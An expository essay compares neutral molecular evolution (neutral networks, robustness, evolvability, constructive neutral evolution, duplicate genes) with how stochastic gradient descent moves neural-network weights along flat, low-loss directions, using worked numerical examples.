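# Neutral evolution compared with the movement of neural networks along flat loss directions

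## Many genotypes for one trait, many weight settings for one loss

Neutral evolution is genetic change that does not affect how well organisms survive and reproduce. A population can keep changing this way for a very long time because many different gene sequences usually produce the same working trait. Similarly, an artificial neural network contains adjustable numbers, often billions, and a great many settings of these numbers perform equally well on the data it learns from. The usual training method keeps changing the numbers after performance on those data stops improving. Biologists have long studied how neutral change can bring a population within one mutation of a new trait. Continued training could likewise bring a network within a small change of new behaviour.

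### Mutation, selection and drift

An organism's genotype is its hereditary sequence of DNA or RNA letters. Its phenotype is what the sequence produces, from the shape of one molecule to the plan of a whole body, and its fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave. A mutation is a change in the sequence. The University of Bath press release *No need to rewrite Darwin’s theory of evolution, study finds* (2026) describes the classical picture of evolution as two steps, in which mutation generates variation and then natural selection and other forces act on it. The first step seems to be independent of the second. Sofia Radrizzani and Laurence Hurst analysed the largest collection so far of spontaneous mutations in the bacterium *E. coli* and in baker's yeast, and found no evidence that important genes mutate less often than others.

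Selection is the spread of variants whose carriers leave more offspring. Genetic drift is random change in how common a variant is. Each generation inherits its genes from a limited number of parents, so a variant's share rises and falls even when the variant has no effect. Most new variants die out within a few generations, but occasionally one spreads to every member of the population, which geneticists call fixation.

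Neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene holds 2N copies. If a neutral mutation arises in each copy with probability μ per generation, 2Nμ new ones appear every generation, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of reaching fixation. Multiplying the two gives a rate of μ fixed mutations per generation.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura built a theory of molecular evolution on this reasoning in 1968. Kimura (1991) later argued in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution* that the random fixation of neutral mutants causes the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes at the molecular level, and that most genetic variation within species is neutral or very nearly so. The theory allows for adaptation and for harmful mutations, which selection removes. One of his arguments, as the review *Molecular Population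 Genetics* recounts, was that species held too much variation, and proteins had changed too often, for selection to account for either without an impossibly large loss of offspring.

Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in 1973 to mutations with small effects, most of them slightly harmful. Write s for the proportional change in fitness that a mutation causes, and N for the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. In organisms with one copy of each gene, the chance of fixation for a new mutation is approximately

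(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In Ohta's nearly neutral theory, neutrality is a matter of degree. A mutation behaves as if it were neutral when the size of its effect on fitness, s, is small compared with 1/N, where N is the population size. For example, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in ten thousand reaches fixation about 90 per cent as often as a neutral mutation in a population of 1,000, but practically never in a population of a million.

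Biologists still dispute how much of evolution is neutral. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, reports estimates of the adaptive share of amino-acid changes in proteins that range from nearly zero to roughly 90 per cent, depending on the species, the genes and the method. He concludes that the data have refuted the claim that most observable changes are neutral, but have also shown beyond dispute that drift matters in protein evolution. More recently, Siliang Song, Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues challenged neutral theory by estimating the effects of mutations from large laboratory screens. According to a reviewer's summary in the paper's *Peer Review File*, they put beneficial mutations at around 1 per cent of those that alter a protein, far more than earlier work had assumed. They argue that molecular evolution looks neutral because environments change, and a mutation that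 helps in one environment may be harmful in the next. Their data come from yeast and *E. coli*, and Zhang told SciTechDaily that multicellular organisms still need the same test. The exact neutral share is secondary for a comparison with neural networks, which requires only that populations can travel far through equivalent genotypes. Neither Galtier's conclusion nor Song's result rules that out.

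### Neutral networks

Such travel depends on which genotypes lie next to which. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review the theory of this geometry. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at a single position. A genotype-phenotype map assigns each genotype its trait, and a fitness landscape assigns each one its fitness, which many authors picture as height. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same trait or fitness in which single mutations connect every member to every other. (The word "network" here means a web of genotypes and has nothing to do with neural networks.)

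Two genotypes can have the same trait even when no series of neutral mutations connects them. In RNA, for example, a molecule is a chain of four kinds of letter, A, C, G and U, and it folds because G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. Consider two positions that face each other in a fold, and suppose that the molecule keeps its shape as long as they pair. A molecule with G and C at these positions can mutate to G and U, and then to A and U, without losing its shape, whereas changing directly from G–C to A–U would take two mutations at once. Six combinations pair in all, but they form two separate neutral networks of three, so any series of single mutations at these positions from G–C to C–G breaks the pair on the way.

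Six single mutations are possible at the two positions. Two of them keep the positions paired if the molecule has the middle combination, G–U, but only one does if it has G–C or A–U. The share of small changes that leave the trait unchanged is called robustness, and it varies from point to point on the same neutral network.

Genotypes that share a phenotype can also differ in which other phenotypes are one mutation away. Srivastava and colleagues draw a small landscape where four genotypes share a "red" phenotype. One of them has a robustness of one half, and its neighbours include a yellow and a green genotype. Evolvability is the capacity to produce new, potentially useful traits by mutation. The four red genotypes together border three other phenotypes, so the red phenotype has an evolvability of three. A genotype that is one mutation away from a new trait is called an exit. Neutral change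 can also store cryptic variation, which consists of genetic differences that have no visible effect until the environment or the rest of the genome changes. It can add parts and dependencies to an organism that selection never favoured, a process called constructive neutral evolution.

Real maps are far larger than these examples. An RNA chain of 100 letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and Srivastava and colleagues list a large excess of genotypes over phenotypes as a general property of genotype-phenotype maps. Most phenotypes have few genotypes, while a few have enormous numbers of them.

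### Weights, loss and the curve w₁·w₂ = 1

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output. Its adjustable numbers are called weights. Training uses a set of examples and a training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on those examples are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the downhill direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes at each step from a small random selection of examples, called a batch. Batches differ, so the estimate is noisy, and SGD can keep changing the weights even where the slope of the full training loss is zero. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller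 and more specialised set of examples.

Slopes describe the loss only to a first approximation. The Hessian is a table of the loss's curvatures, showing how each slope changes as each weight changes. Near a minimum, the loss rises steeply on both sides in a direction of large curvature and hardly rises in a direction of zero curvature.

The smallest useful example has two weights. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, study a model that multiplies its input x first by w₁ and then by w₂. The desired output is x itself plus random error that averages zero. With errors of variance one, the expected loss is

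(w₁·w₂ − 1)² + 1.

The last term is unavoidable because no model can predict the random error. The first term is zero whenever w₁·w₂ = 1, which holds at (1, 1), (2, ½), (10, 0.1) and all along a curve through those points. This curve is the model's low-loss set, meaning the weight settings whose loss is equal or nearly equal to the minimum. A flat direction is one along which the loss changes little or not at all.

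At each point on the curve, the Hessian has zero curvature along the curve and a curvature of 2(w₁² + w₂²) across it. The curvature across it is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½), so the valley has a level floor but walls of varying steepness. Each flat direction is also flat only locally. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) leaves the curve, though the loss rises by only t⁴, which is 0.0001 for t = 0.1. The weights have to follow the curve to stay at the minimum.

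In larger models, the set of low-loss weight settings can have many dimensions. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of ten weights and a loss equal to the sum of the squares of eight of them. The other two weights can take any value without changing the loss, so the minima form a plane.

Gradient descent with very small steps would stop where it first met the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, whereas SGD keeps moving along the curve in a preferred direction. Arditi and colleagues found that it settles near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). This is noise-induced bias, meaning systematic movement along a low-loss set caused by gradient noise and finite step size. Drift here means only undirected random change, for both weights and genes.

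### Two kinds of flat direction

Every point on the curve w₁·w₂ = 1 computes the same function, so moving along it does not change the output for any input. Such a direction is called a symmetry direction, and ordinary neural networks have many of them. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. Doubling the weights leading into such a unit and halving those leading out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Murfet calls symmetries like this generic because they exist at almost every weight setting. Others exist only at particular settings. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output.

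Other directions are flat because of gaps in the data. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a set of animal pictures in which some of the dogs are huskies in snow and no other animal has snow behind it. A network trained on them might label anything with a white background a dog, including a fox in the snow. In a stricter version of this example, suppose every dog in the training pictures stands in snow and no other animal does. A model computes its score for "dog" as *a* times the presence of a dog's shape plus *b* times the presence of snow, and the correct score is 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. Every pair of weights with *a* + *b* = 1 then fits the training pictures perfectly, so the training loss is the same everywhere on that line. But the model gives a fox in the snow a score of 0 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a score of 1 when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

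A goal here means what a trained network's behaviour consistently brings about, including in situations outside its training. Movement along a symmetry direction leaves every output unchanged, so it cannot change a goal. Movement along the line a + b = 1 changes what the model does with foxes, and in a more capable network, movement along a similar direction could change what the network's behaviour brings about in situations that training never covered. Such movement may also leave a latent disposition, a tendency that does not show on the training inputs but that new inputs or a little further training expose. SGD does not necessarily move along a flat direction. In this simple model, each batch changes a and b by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant. When a and b are themselves products of several weights, the amounts can differ.

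Symmetry directions matter indirectly, by affecting later training, as the two examples show when combined. Suppose a and b are each the product of two weights and both equal ½, but a comes from the balanced pair (0.71, 0.71) and b from the lopsided pair (2, ¼). The model is then fine-tuned, in small steps, on pictures of dogs in snow with a target score of 1.2. A gradient step changes each product in proportion to the sum of the squares of its two weights, which is about 1 for a and about 4 for b. Most of the increase therefore goes to b, which ends near 0.66, while a ends near 0.54. If both pairs had been balanced, each product would have ended at 0.6. The fine-tuned model's score for a fox in snow therefore depends on how the weights were balanced within each pair, which had affected no output before fine-tuning.

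Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, tested the biological comparison directly, with a mostly negative result. Earlier work on genotype-phenotype maps had found that the number of genotypes per trait affects how well evolution copes with alternating environments. Skriloff trained small neural networks alternately on two tasks and measured how well they coped with both. The corresponding quantity for the networks, the share of random weight settings that solve the tasks, explained at most 0.03 per cent of the variation in the results over 9,720 runs, while the degree to which the tasks disagreed explained between 50 and 94 per cent. Skriloff suggests that a population samples many points of a neutral set at once, while a single SGD run occupies one point and responds to the slopes there. The result is a reason for caution in applying conclusions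 about populations to single training runs. However, each task in the main experiment covered all 128 inputs that its function can take, so a network that had fitted them had no unseen inputs on which to behave differently. The experiment therefore did not test the flat directions that come from gaps in the data.

### The question

Biologists who study fitness landscapes call a path accessible if every mutation on it raises fitness. In work on genotype-phenotype maps they also allow neutral steps, which can make more destinations reachable. The corresponding question for a neural network is whether undirected movement along a low-loss set can bring the weights to an exit, a point from which one small step leads to lower loss or to a new behaviour, when descent alone would have missed it. For this to happen, the set has to extend from where training first reaches it to such an exit, which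 even a large set may not do. The movement that SGD actually produces, including its noise-induced bias, also has to carry the weights there within the length of a real training run.

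## Theory: how a population moves over a neutral network

Whether a population reaches an exit depends in part on how fast neutral mutations carry it along its neutral network. Kimura showed that neutral mutations reach fixation at the same rate as they arise. This is because some lines of descent end in every generation, so after enough time all 2N copies of a gene in a population of N individuals descend from just one of today's copies. If the copies do not differ in fitness, each has the same chance of being that ancestor, so a new neutral mutation, which begins in a single copy, has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation.

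The rule can fail for mutations that are neutral only in combination with certain other genes. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011), in *Epistasis Increases the Rate of Conditionally Neutral Substitution in an Adapting Population*, found that these mutations can accumulate faster while a population is adapting.

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen apply the same reasoning to movement on a neutral network in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. Suppose each of M individuals carries one copy of the sequence, each copy mutates at one position with probability μ per generation, and Mμ is far below one. Then all individuals have the same genotype nearly all the time. A mutant appears with probability Mμ per generation. If it is off the network, selection soon removes it, and if it is on the network, it takes over the population with probability 1/M. The population therefore behaves like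 a single walker that picks a neighbouring genotype at random and moves there only if it is on the network. It leaves each genotype at a rate of μ times that genotype's robustness. In the RNA pair that can change from G–C to G–U to A–U, where each genotype has six possible mutations, a small population leaves G–C at a rate of μ/6 and G–U at a rate of μ/3.

### New shapes along an RNA network

Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana, Martijn Huynen, Peter Stadler and others explored much larger networks in the 1990s with programs that predict how an RNA sequence folds. They defined the phenotype as the molecule's shape, meaning the list of positions that pair with one another. Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, credits Schuster's group with first showing, in 1994, that sequences with the same shape are often connected by single mutations. These networks extend through large regions of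 sequence space.

Neutral networks are large because there are far fewer shapes than sequences. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 1.1 × 10¹² 20-letter sequences fold into only 11,218 shapes, and a tenth of the shapes account for 95 per cent of the sequences. These common shapes therefore have nearly a billion sequences each on average. A few mutations are enough to get from the sequences of any one shape to almost every other shape, a property biologists call shape-space covering.

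A shape's sequences can still fall into separate networks. Van Nimwegen and colleagues studied a shape with 18 letters and six pairs. The letter combinations that can form a pair belong to two sets, and no neutral mutation moves a pair from one set to the other, so the sequences split into 2⁶ = 64 groups. In the one group they analysed, the sequences with the right shape formed two networks, of 51,028 and 5,169 sequences.

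Wagner counted how many new shapes adjoin such networks. He used sequences of 30 letters, and each sequence had 90 neighbours. For each of 25,000 common shapes, he generated 100 sequences that fold into it and listed the other shapes found among each sequence's neighbours. For the median shape, about 60 per cent of the entries in the 100 lists were distinct, compared with the 1 per cent expected if all the lists had been identical. Different parts of a neutral network therefore border largely different sets of shapes.

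The closer two sequences are, the more they overlap in the shapes they can reach by one mutation. For RNA of 40 letters, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, estimated that a sequence has about 19 other shapes within one mutation, out of more than 60,000 possible, and that one neutral mutation replaces about 30 per cent of those 19. A population that stays at one genotype therefore has access only to the same 19 or so shapes, while each neutral step brings roughly six new ones within reach.

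### Where a large population gathers

The lone walker spends equal time at every genotype on the network, because a step from one genotype to its neighbour is as likely as the step back. On the path G–C, G–U, A–U, the three genotypes have 1, 2 and 1 neutral neighbours, so the walker has 4/3 neutral neighbours on average.

A large population with many mutants in every generation distributes itself differently. Write e for the share of the population at each end of the path and m for the share in the middle. In one generation, each genotype keeps the individuals that did not mutate and receives mutants from its neighbours on the network. The shares can stay constant only if the supply from neighbours is proportional to the share already there. An end receives mutants from the middle alone, while the middle receives them from both ends, which gives

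m = λe and 2e = λm.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives λ² = 2, so λ = √2, or about 1.41. Each end holds 29.3 per cent of the population, and the middle holds 41.4 per cent. The mean number of neutral neighbours is 0.293 × 1 + 0.414 × 2 + 0.293 × 1, which is again √2.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues proved that this holds in general. The adjacency matrix of a network is a table with a row and a column for every genotype and a 1 wherever two genotypes are neighbours. Its largest eigenvalue is the λ of the calculation above and equals the mean number of neutral neighbours in a large population. Neither the mutation rate nor the fitness of the genotypes off the network affects it, provided that those genotypes are much less fit. Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann (2005), in *Evolution of Genetic Potential*, found nearly the same figures in a model with three equivalent gene variants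 in a row and two less fit ones, where the three equivalent variants settled at 29.1, 41.2 and 29.2 per cent.

The population gathers at the middle genotype, G–U, because fewer offspring fail there. Four of the six possible mutations destroy the pair at G–U, compared with five at either end, which gives G–U a very weak advantage of μ/6. Under nearly neutral theory, this advantage matters only if it is larger than about 1/M, so Mμ must be well above 6.

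In the network of 51,028 RNA sequences they tested, each sequence had between 1 and 24 neutral neighbours out of 54, with an average of 12.0. The largest eigenvalue was about 15.7. In simulated populations of 10,000 molecules, the average number of neutral neighbours converged on that value whether the population started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. The population average stayed near 12.0 when Mμ was below one and levelled off at 15.7 only when Mμ was above about 500.

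A population that gathers at robust genotypes is less likely to leave its neutral network by mutation, though the effect is small in this case. With 15.7 neutral neighbours instead of 12.0, it produces about 9 per cent fewer mutants with a different shape. A changing environment can reverse this tendency. Meyers and colleagues modelled a protein position where selection alternately favoured water-repelling and water-attracting amino acids. When the mutation rate was 10⁻⁵ and each phase lasted between roughly ten and a million generations, populations stayed near the edge of their neutral networks, where a single mutation leads to the other type of amino acid.

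Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, proved that a large population is always more robust than the network's average if mutation is equally likely in both directions, all genotypes off the network have zero fitness, and genotypes on it differ in robustness. If mutation is biased towards genotypes with few neutral neighbours, a population can end up less robust than the average. He also doubts that the steady state describes whole genomes, which have far more possible genotypes than any population has members. Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, add that a mutation that makes one small part of a large genome more robust brings a correspondingly small advantage. The theory is therefore most secure for single molecules. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in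 sufficiently large populations*, confirmed it in the laboratory with a single protein.

At high mutation rates, robustness can even outweigh faster reproduction. Claus Wilke and colleagues reported this in 2001 from populations of digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors, under the name "survival of the flattest". The arithmetic is simple if mutants that lose their function leave no offspring. A type with fitness w and robustness r then grows by a factor of w × (1 − μ(1 − r)) per generation, where μ is the chance that an offspring carries a mutation. Compare a fast type with w = 1.25 and r = 0.2 with a slow one with w = 1 and r = 0.5:

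| Mutation probability μ | Growth of fast type | Growth of slow, robust type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The fast type wins below a mutation probability of one half, and the slower, more robust type wins above it. The effect gets its name from the fitness landscape, where the slow type occupies a lower but flatter hill. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) later confirmed the effect in a virus in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*. SGD noise also drove the weights to the flattest points of the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, although a single training run has no competing types.

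### Two waits for a fitter type

Populations often remain at the same fitness for a long time and then improve suddenly. Two kinds of obstacle can cause the delay, and van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) calculated the wait for each in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*. The first is a fitness valley, where less fit genotypes surround the population and a lineage must accumulate several harmful mutations to cross to a fitter type. The second occurs when a neutral path leads to a fitter type, but the population must drift among equally fit genotypes until it finds a rare exit.

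For a valley that takes w mutations to cross, the wait is proportional to

(1 / (w!·M·μ)) × (ln σ / μ)^(w−1).

Here μ is the mutation probability per position, and σ is the fitness of the present type divided by the fitness in the valley. The formula follows from the fate of single lineages. In each generation, around wMμ lineages enter the valley by a useful first mutation. Competition with the fitter majority ends a lineage after about 1/ln σ generations, so its chance of gaining any particular further mutation before then is about μ/ln σ. It needs w − 1 further mutations, in any order. Because μ is usually tiny compared with ln σ, each additional mutation multiplies the wait by a large factor.

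For the search, the wait is roughly

V / (M·ν·μ),

where V is the number of genotypes on the neutral network and ν is their average number of neutral neighbours. Between them, M individuals try about Mνμ neutral changes per generation, and they may have to go through most of the network before one finds the exit. The wait grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

Setting the two expressions equal shows how much of a neutral network a population can explore in the time it takes to cross one valley. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's example, the mutation rate is one in a million, the valley lowers fitness by 1 per cent and is three mutations wide, and each genotype has 60 neutral neighbours. The population explores about a billion neutral genotypes before it crosses. By the same formula, widening the valley to four mutations would make the crossing take about 2,500 times as long,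 whereas making it ten times as deep would make the crossing take about 90 times as long. The width of a valley therefore matters more than its depth. When noise pushes a physical particle over an energy barrier, the crossing time instead rises exponentially with the barrier's height and hardly depends on its width. The two cases differ because the whole particle has to climb the barrier, whereas most of a population stays on its peak while a few mutants cross the valley.

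The valley formula no longer applies when the present type's advantage is too small for selection to hold the population at its peak. This happens when ln σ falls below about Lμ, where L is the number of positions in the sequence. The population then wanders through the valley as if all genotypes there were neutral, and crossing it becomes a search problem.

Simulations matched the valley theory closely, but matched the search formula only to an order of magnitude. With sequences of ten binary positions, the wait fell as the ¾ power of population size and the 4/3 power of the mutation rate, whereas the simple formula has a power of one for both. Doubling the population cut the wait by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the mutation rate cut it by about 2.5. The members of a population are related and cluster together, so additional members partly search the same sequences, while a higher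 mutation rate also spreads the cluster out. A larger population still greatly shortened the wait. With 250 individuals, the population found an exit four mutations away after about 227 generations, compared with about 23,000 calculated for a single walker.

A neutral path, where one exists, is therefore usually the faster way out, but it can still be very slow. Srivastava and colleagues call a network that holds a population for too long an entropic trap. In Biomorphs, a computer model of developing body shapes, 32 per cent of simulated walks were still on such a network after a million steps, and the rest ended on a local fitness peak. Some exits are also much easier to find than others. The review describes work by Schaper and Louis in which populations on a neutral network reached phenotypes produced by many genotypes orders of magnitude sooner than those produced by few. In their RNA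 model, a common phenotype could take over even when a rarer, fitter one was accessible.

### Does robustness help or hinder?

If more mutations leave the phenotype unchanged, fewer can produce a new one, so robustness should reduce evolvability. But robustness also connects genotypes into neutral networks, which lead to new phenotypes. Biologists had evidence for both views.

Wagner reconciles the two views by distinguishing genotypes from phenotypes. A genotype's robustness and evolvability depend only on its neighbours. A phenotype's robustness is the average over all its genotypes, and its evolvability is the number of different phenotypes next to any of them. In a sample of 75,000 RNA sequences, robustness and evolvability had a rank correlation of −0.64. Across 25,000 RNA shapes, which are the phenotypes, the correlation was +0.55. A robust shape tends to have a larger neutral network,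 and a larger network has more neighbouring genotypes.

The positive correlation may come partly from how Wagner estimated evolvability. He could not examine whole networks, so he counted the new shapes next to 100 of a shape's sequences and multiplied that number by the shape's frequency, which itself had a correlation of 0.64 with robustness. He also tried a stricter meaning of evolvability, the ease with which a blind random walk finds one particular target shape. He found that this did not depend on robustness, so a large network may not make a specified phenotype easier to reach, even though it borders many new ones.

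*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* raises a further objection, that Wagner's argument concerns the fixed geometry of genotypes and leaves out how populations evolve. A population occupies only a small part of its network at any time, and what it can soon reach depends on that part.

Draghi and colleagues added the missing dynamics with a model in which a mutation is neutral with probability q, the robustness. Otherwise it produces one of the K phenotypes accessible from that genotype, which are drawn at random from P alternatives. Each neutral mutation leads to a new draw of K phenotypes. The environment then changes so that one of the P alternatives becomes the fittest, and the model gives the average time until that phenotype appears.

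A genotype is "adaptable" if the required phenotype is among the K it can mutate to, which has probability K/P. An adaptable individual produces that phenotype with probability μ(1 − q)/K per birth. The average chance over all genotypes is therefore μ(1 − q)/P, which always falls as robustness rises. Robustness can help only by making the population more varied. For example, with K = 5 and P = 100, a population with a single genotype has a 5 per cent chance of being adaptable, and otherwise has to wait for a neutral mutation that changes which phenotypes it can reach. With 20 unrelated neutral genotypes, the chance that at least one is adaptable is 64 per cent.

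The effect of robustness on adaptation depends on K and P. If every phenotype is accessible from every genotype (K = P), all individuals are adaptable from the start and robustness only slows adaptation. If K is well below P, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate robustness. With too little robustness, the population lacks variety, and with too much, its adaptable members rarely produce new phenotypes. The best level rises as K/P falls. RNA clearly fits the second case, with about 19 accessible shapes out of more than 60,000, and simulated RNA populations adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. The pattern also held when neutral mutations replaced only some of the accessible phenotypes and when the alternatives were harmful instead of lethal.

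A larger population or a higher mutation rate also brings the result closer to the simple expectation that robustness slows adaptation, presumably because such a population already contains adaptable members. Variety is most valuable where it is scarce, and a single walker has none at any one moment. It can only sample one set of accessible phenotypes after another, at the rate it takes neutral steps.

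## Theory: how complexity can grow without selection

A small population spends equal time at every genotype of a neutral network. In constructive neutral evolution, most of those genotypes need more working parts than the one where the population started, so the population usually ends up needing more parts even though its trait and fitness stay the same. Biologists measure this complexity by counting the parts, or the interactions between parts, that a system needs to function.

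### From RNA editing to a general theory

The idea began with trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that include the cause of sleeping sickness. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into a messenger RNA and then reads the message three letters at a time. In trypanosomes' mitochondria, the compartments that supply the cell's energy, many newly copied messages can't be read correctly because most of their U's are missing. The cell then inserts the missing letters. Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011) report in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity* that one species, *Trypanosoma brucei*, inserts 2,965 U's and deletes 318, using more than 1,000 short "guide" RNAs and more than 70 proteins. The edited messages produce ordinary proteins that other organisms make without editing.

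Patrick Covello and Michael Gray proposed in 1993 that RNA editing could have arisen without being useful. Poole and Lai (2017) summarise their model in *Emergence of RNA editing in an evolution experiment*. In the model, the enzymes that alter the RNA are present from the start. A genetic change that only those enzymes can correct then spreads through the whole population by drift, and from then on the cell needs them.

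*On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 1999) showed that guide RNAs must be older than the damage they repair. A guide RNA can specify a missing letter because it derives from a duplicate of part of the gene itself. If the duplication had happened after the gene lost the letter, the guide would lack it too. The more familiar explanation, that the genes deteriorated first and editing evolved to repair them, therefore fails for guide RNAs.

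Stoltzfus also named the theory and gave it its general form. In his account, the three ingredients are a capacity that the organism does not yet need, interactions that make one mutation harmless in the presence of another gene, and a bias in the kinds of variation that arise. He applied them to editing, to duplicate genes, to the scrambled genes of single-celled organisms called ciliates, and to the spliceosome, the machine that cuts unwanted stretches out of messenger RNA. Gray, Lukeš, W. Ford Doolittle and others took up the theory a decade later in *Irremediable complexity?* (2010) and described the process as ratchet-like. Lukeš and colleagues extended the theory to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell.

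### How a dependency forms

The fungus *Neurospora* provides a simple case. Some of its mitochondrial genes contain introns, stretches that must come out of the RNA before the cell can use it. Many introns of this type fold into a shape that lets them cut themselves out. Some in *Neurospora* can do so only with the help of the protein CYT-18, whose usual function is to attach an amino acid to one of the small RNAs used in building proteins.

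The process starts with spare capacity. In some related species, CYT-18 binds to introns without helping to remove them, so the binding probably existed before any intron depended on it. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025) cites estimates that up to 20 per cent of protein interactions may be chance contacts of this kind, with no effect on fitness.

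A mutation then weakens the intron's own fold. In most organisms this would be harmful, since the intron would stay in the RNA and spoil the gene's product. But if CYT-18 is already holding the intron in shape, the mutation is neutral and can spread by drift. Lukeš and colleagues call this protection presuppression, because it is in place before the mutation occurs.

If the mutation does spread, the intron then needs the protein. A mutation that stopped CYT-18 from binding would have been harmless before, but now selection removes it. The cell depends on one more interaction but works no better. Further mutations can weaken the intron at other points, and each makes a return to independence less likely.

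Selection still removes harmful variants in this account, but no variant spreads because it is better. If the intron broke first and CYT-18 later adapted to help it, the population would have to cross a fitness valley. Presuppression allows the population to reach the same end point along a neutral path.

### The ratchet as a two-state chain

Whether dependencies accumulate depends on how often mutations create them and how often mutations remove them. Suppose that a system either depends on a helper or does not. While the helper is present, both states work equally well, so changes in both directions are neutral and reach fixation at the rate at which they arise. Let v be the rate of mutations that remove the dependency, and suppose that mutations creating it are 20 times as frequent. In a large collection of such systems, of which a share p is dependent, 20v(1 − p) become dependent in each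 generation and vp become independent. The share stops changing when

20(1 − p) = p, so p = 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

The starting point does not affect this result, but reaching it takes time. If every system starts out independent, the dependent share after t generations is (20/21)(1 − e^(−21vt)). If v is one in a hundred million, the share takes about 3.3 million generations to get halfway to 20/21.

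The word "ratchet" is therefore slightly misleading, because single dependencies do reverse, and 1 system in 21 is independent at any time. Reversal becomes rare only when several dependencies accumulate. If a system can come to depend on its helper at five separate points, each with the same 20-to-1 bias, the chance that all five are free of dependence at once is (1/21)⁵, or about one in four million.

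The calculation also assumes that the helper stays. CYT-18 stays because the cell needs it to make proteins. A guide RNA has no other known function, so the cell can lose it whenever no site depends on it. For such a helper, the first dependency has to arise before the helper is lost, and several dependencies protect it from loss much better than one does.

Stoltzfus worked out the editing case on these lines. A single guide RNA covers n places where the gene could lose a letter and editing could restore it. Suppose that deletions are r times as frequent as insertions. If k of the n places already need editing, a deletion can strike any of the other n − k, while only an insertion at one of the k can undo a loss. Gains therefore outnumber losses by

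r(n − k) / k.

With 12 sites and r = 4, a message with one edited site is 44 times as likely to gain a second as to lose the first. Gains and losses balance when the ratio of edited to unedited sites equals r, so on average 9.6 of the 12 sites need editing. The chance that none of the n sites needs editing is then (r + 1)⁻ⁿ, or about one in 244 million here.

In a stretch of one *Trypanosoma cruzi* messenger RNA, editing supplies 74 of the 81 U's, which would put r at about 10. That estimate comes from the pattern the model is meant to explain, so it cannot count as evidence for the model. Stoltzfus proposed comparing it with the mutation bias of the enzyme that copies the DNA, but nobody had measured that bias at the time.

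Complexity can grow even when no single kind of mutation is more frequent than its reverse. Ciliates keep a reserve copy of their genome in which genes are split into pieces, and they reassemble the pieces when they build the working copy. If reassembly also works when the pieces are out of order, rearrangements of the reserve copy are neutral. Eight pieces have 5,160,960 distinct arrangements of order and orientation, and only one is unscrambled. A population that wandered evenly among just a small fraction of these arrangements would almost never return to the unscrambled one.

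The bias can also favour simplicity. If the rates in the two-state chain were swapped, only 1 system in 21 would be dependent. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit call this process reductive neutral evolution, and they reject any general law that organisms become more complex. The theory predicts that complexity will grow only where there is spare capacity and more of the tolerated changes add dependencies than remove them.

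### Three fates of a duplicate gene

Gene duplication creates spare capacity directly. An error in copying DNA can leave an organism with two copies of a gene, or of its whole genome, where one was enough. Biologists long recognised two possible outcomes. Usually one copy would collect damaging mutations and stop working, while the other kept the original function. Occasionally one copy would gain a useful new function, and selection would then keep both.

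In *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (1999), Force, Lynch and colleagues argued that too many duplicates survive for this to be the whole explanation. If mutations disable each copy at rate u per generation, the chance that a pair has lost one copy after t generations is 1 − e^(−2ut). With u at one in a million, a pair loses a copy after 500,000 generations on average, and after ten million generations only about two pairs in a billion would still have both. Yet in fish lineages whose whole genome doubled 50 to 100 million years ago, between 30 and 75 per cent of the duplicates still work. In maize, 72 per cent have lasted 11 million years. Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most of these genes had acquired new functions.

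They proposed a third fate, subfunctionalization, in which each copy loses a different part of the original function and the organism comes to need both. Many genes are active in several tissues, and a separate stretch of DNA, called a regulatory region, switches the gene on in each. A gene might have one regulatory region for the fin and another for the brain. After duplication, one copy may lose its fin region and the other its brain region. Neither copy can then disappear, because each is the only one active in its tissue.

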